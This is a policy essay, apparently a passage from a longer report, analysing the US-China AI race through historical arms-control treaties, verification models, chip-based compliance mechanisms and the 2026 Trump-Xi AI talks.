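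Nearly all of this evidence is about rivalry between companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic would compete even if China had no AI industry. The race between states does harm mainly by discouraging governments from intervening. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on government review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way". Ferguson reports that the version Trump signed on June 2 only asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Arbel and Tokson quote the view of Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims don't fully match people's.

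Military haste also risks what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that serious fighting begins before anyone understands what is happening. Qing Yuan warns that AI shortens the time commanders have to decide and that a machine's misjudgement could rapidly escalate a conflict.

There is good evidence that haste increases risk, but almost none about the size of the increase. No one has measured how much the race with China adds to the chance of a disaster, although models of a race to AGI depend heavily on that number.

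### Who gains from the claim that China must be beaten

Glaser blames many bad arms races on domestic groups that profit from them. Several groups in the American debate about AI may fit this description. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Ferguson says the fund raised more than $125 million in a year. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of an industry association who called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Graylin observes that the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI laboratories and their investors, who want light regulation and government money.

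Voters do not seem to be driving the policy. In a poll that Ferguson cites, 76% of Americans said AI needs regulation, and almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more of it. Lobbying is one explanation for why policy differs from public opinion. Another is that officials sincerely believe the country must not slow down. Senator Chuck Schumer appears to believe this too, and as a Democrat he has no reason to help Trump.

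An interested party can still be right, and the critics have interests too. Graylin spent his career in American business with China, which export controls have hurt. Chinese officials who want the export controls lifted have reason to play down the rivalry, and Huawei benefits when the Chinese government discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

A useful test of each policy is how much it would add to the American lead. Controls on chips and faster approval for power stations affect computing power, where the lead is largest. A ban on state AI laws would affect computing power much less, since most of those laws don't limit how many chips a company can buy or how much electricity it can use. When lobbyists cite China to defend a measure that would barely affect the race, domestic interest is the more likely explanation, as it was when supporters of MIRVs exaggerated Soviet progress.

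## Whether agreements are a real alternative to racing

By Glaser's standard, a state should race only if it has no better option. The obvious alternative is an agreement with the rival to limit arms. Great powers have rarely reached such agreements, but they did for battleships in 1922, missile defences in 1972 and medium-range missiles in 1987.

### Three treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began a new round of battleship building. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped it. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years. Japan had the most to save. It spent about a third of its government budget on the navy in 1921, but well under a quarter a few years later.

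Japan accepted the smaller fleet partly because Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their bases in Hong Kong, Guam and the Philippines. Without stronger bases, neither country could easily fight near Japan, so each navy had the advantage in its own waters.

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in building cruisers instead. A second treaty in 1930 closed most of this gap for the three largest navies. Japan later withdrew over the unequal ratio, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. It had given two years' notice, which gave its rivals time to respond.

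The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they cut this to one site. Neither could build the nationwide shield that McNamara had expected to set off a race in offensive missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that arms control can aim at disarmament, stability or advantage, and that the Nixon administration combined all three in this treaty. The two rivals therefore didn't have to want the limits for the same reason. But both kept adding warheads to their missiles, and in 2002 the United States withdrew to build wider defences.

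The third treaty began with a buildup. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate in the meantime. In 1982 the two chief negotiators privately outlined a compromise that would have left each side with 75 launchers in Europe, but neither government accepted it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

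Talks resumed in 1985. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and each let inspectors monitor one of its missile plants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts the agreement among the treaties that steadied competition between East and West. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

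### Building arms to gain a bargain

NATO arguably secured the 1987 INF Treaty by first building missiles it could trade away. The Soviet Union had little reason to give up missiles it already had in return for American missiles that did not exist. After the United States built them, the Soviet Union agreed to give up more than two missiles for every American one.

The new American missiles probably made an agreement to abolish such missiles possible by giving NATO something to trade, but they might have achieved little under a different Soviet leader. Their deployment at first ended the talks, and the Soviet concessions came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. He wanted to spend less on the armed forces, and in 1988 he announced large cuts in Soviet troops without asking for anything in return. The years of deployment were also tense. Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO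 nuclear exercise in November 1983, though historians disagree about how dangerous this was.

The United States also had something to trade in the other two cases. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap fifteen capital ships that American yards were building. In 1969 Nixon's officials defended their missile defense system partly as a bargaining chip, and the Senate voted to keep it by a margin of one vote.

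These cases make the strategy look better than it is, because they include only weapons that governments did trade. Kissinger backed long-range cruise missiles in 1973 partly as a bargaining chip, but the armed services came to value them too much to give them up. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, both sides would gain from a deal, but each wants the best terms it can get. A government that keeps building weapons to improve its terms may never reach an agreement.

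AI is also harder to trade away than missiles. A government can't make its researchers forget a method, and a rival may already have copied a trained model. Access to computing power is easier to trade, because Washington can relax its export controls. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China may therefore offer little in return for that concession. If haste makes a disaster more likely, racing to gain a bargaining position is, while it lasts, as dangerous as racing to win.

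### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states pay for arms when they could negotiate the same result and keep the money. They think the usual answer, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. But inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to attack the state they are inspecting.

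In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Each attempt to arm has some chance of succeeding and, if it fails, some chance of being discovered. The watching state rewards restraint with better terms on whatever the two are disputing, and withdraws the reward if it discovers a violation. For a deal to hold, detection must be likely enough that the other state expects to lose more from forfeiting the reward than it would gain from new arms. But inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If adequate detection requires revealing that much, no deal will hold, even though both states would gain from one.

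Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, France insisted that any general arms limit include inspections, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses. Battleships were an exception because spies could count them. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

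The 1987 treaty required inspectors, but its total ban probably made their work less intrusive, since neither side had any banned missiles left to protect and any that an inspector found would be a violation.

Coe and Vaynman treat domestic politics as secondary, arguing that hawks object to treaties mainly because inspections are too weak. That doesn't explain why agreement became possible under Gorbachev, who accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. Her 2026 book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

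### AI as a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. By contrast, nuclear technology occupies only a few separate sites, so an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's other forces. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

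One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable rather than limit AI itself. Members might put cryptographic marks in military systems, run those systems on special chips or separate networks, and make the systems' decisions easier to audit. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to receive military AI from a member.

Governments have created such differences before, though not always on purpose. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, so an observer could easily tell them apart.

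Companies might join the cartel because governments are major customers and being excluded is expensive. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when staying out could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel's main weakness is that a mark identifies only the systems a state chooses to mark, so an army could still use an unmarked civilian model to plan a cyberattack. The proposal also wouldn't slow the development of AGI or make loss of control less likely. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel can work only if cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage and the first state to build AGI can't eliminate its rivals. It is therefore most likely to work when states have the least reason to race. The cartel could also harm countries outside it, which would face stricter rules than its members.

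Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks the specialised factories that make some technologies easy to control. That is true of the models, but the advanced chips they run on are made in such factories, and others hope to use those chips to check compliance with an agreement.

### Checking an agreement through the chips

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a proposed second processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. It could report what the chip had done or block work that broke agreed rules. A country might then prove that it had kept to a training limit without revealing its models, which would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

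Rivals would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own version of the processor. Every chip would carry both versions and lock if they disagreed. An international body would watch the factories and test a random sample. If it tested one chip in a thousand, it would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Small batches matter because a cheater might need only one tampered chip to extract a powerful model. Governments would also have to account for the ordinary AI chips already in use.

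Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to work out when two states would keep such an agreement. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth *U*, and losing the race or suffering a disaster is worth 0. If a race ends in disaster with probability *d*, and the first state to cheat wins with probability *w* if there is no disaster, then cheating is worth *U*(1 − *d*)*w*. Restraint is stable when this is less than 1.

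Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for *U* and 10% a reasonable value for *d*. Cheating then pays only if *w* is above 74%. If the risk of disaster is above one-third, cheating never pays in this game, however likely the cheat is to win. (The paper gives this limit as 1/*U*, or two-thirds, but its own formula implies 1 − 1/*U*.)

The value of *w* depends on how soon the other side discovers the cheating. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of winning if it cheats in secret long enough to build a commanding lead, but only a 50% chance if its rival catches it earlier. The table shows the value of cheating, compared with a value of 1 for restraint.

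| Chance of detection each month | Lead takes 1 month | Lead takes 3 months | Lead takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 1.19 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| **20%** | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| **50%** | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Even weak monitoring is enough to make restraint the better choice when a secret project needs a year to build a lead, but a 20% monthly chance of detection is not enough when it needs only a month. Spies were good enough for monitoring battleships partly because a battleship took years to build. If AI speeds up its own development, secret projects will pay off sooner, so an agreement that is stable today could fail later even if the inspections stay just as good.

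Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, a state would do better by cheating whenever *w* was above 61%, as it is in six of the nine cases in the table.

Detection also deters cheating only if the other side responds. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a government acted on only one discovery in four, a 20% chance of detection would deter no better than a 5% chance with a guaranteed response, and cheating would be worthwhile when a lead takes three months to gain.

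The Cold War record is more mixed than this criticism suggests. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

The risks also depend on the kind of agreement. If the chips only report violations, both sides still have plenty of unrestricted computing power, and a breakdown of the agreement could start a sudden race. If the chips enforce the rules themselves, a state that finds a flaw in the chips can race while its rival's remain restricted.

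A state that is ahead may refuse to join an agreement. With an 80% chance of winning, it would value racing at 1.08 in this game, slightly more than restraint. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions to make up the difference.

### Restraint by one side alone

A government that can't get an agreement could still hold back and hope that its rival follows. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later, with no treaty or inspections. Both governments had reason to fear that Moscow would lose control of its weapons as the Soviet Union broke up, so each gained from the other's restraint, as in a stag hunt.

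The United States gave up biological weapons under Nixon in 1969, which helped to bring about a worldwide ban in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States lost little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A state that gave up a decisive lead in AI would have no such protection against a rival that cheated, except perhaps a secure nuclear force.

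Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that restraint may do little to change a rival's opinion, because people notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well. For AI, this favours limited and reversible steps over a complete halt. For example, a government could slow one kind of training for six months and extend the slowdown only if it could verify that its rival had done something similar.

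### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, their officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). At the Washington summit later that month, the leaders scheduled another round for November and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and sign a memorandum on preventing military crises (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

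In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). American plans were more modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. Sharing these methods could help even rivals, since each could learn to spot a dangerous system without handing over its own. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

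After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific result, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a similar statement about the use of nuclear weapons.

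*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. The understanding also wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI. It is unclear whether the round of AI talks planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
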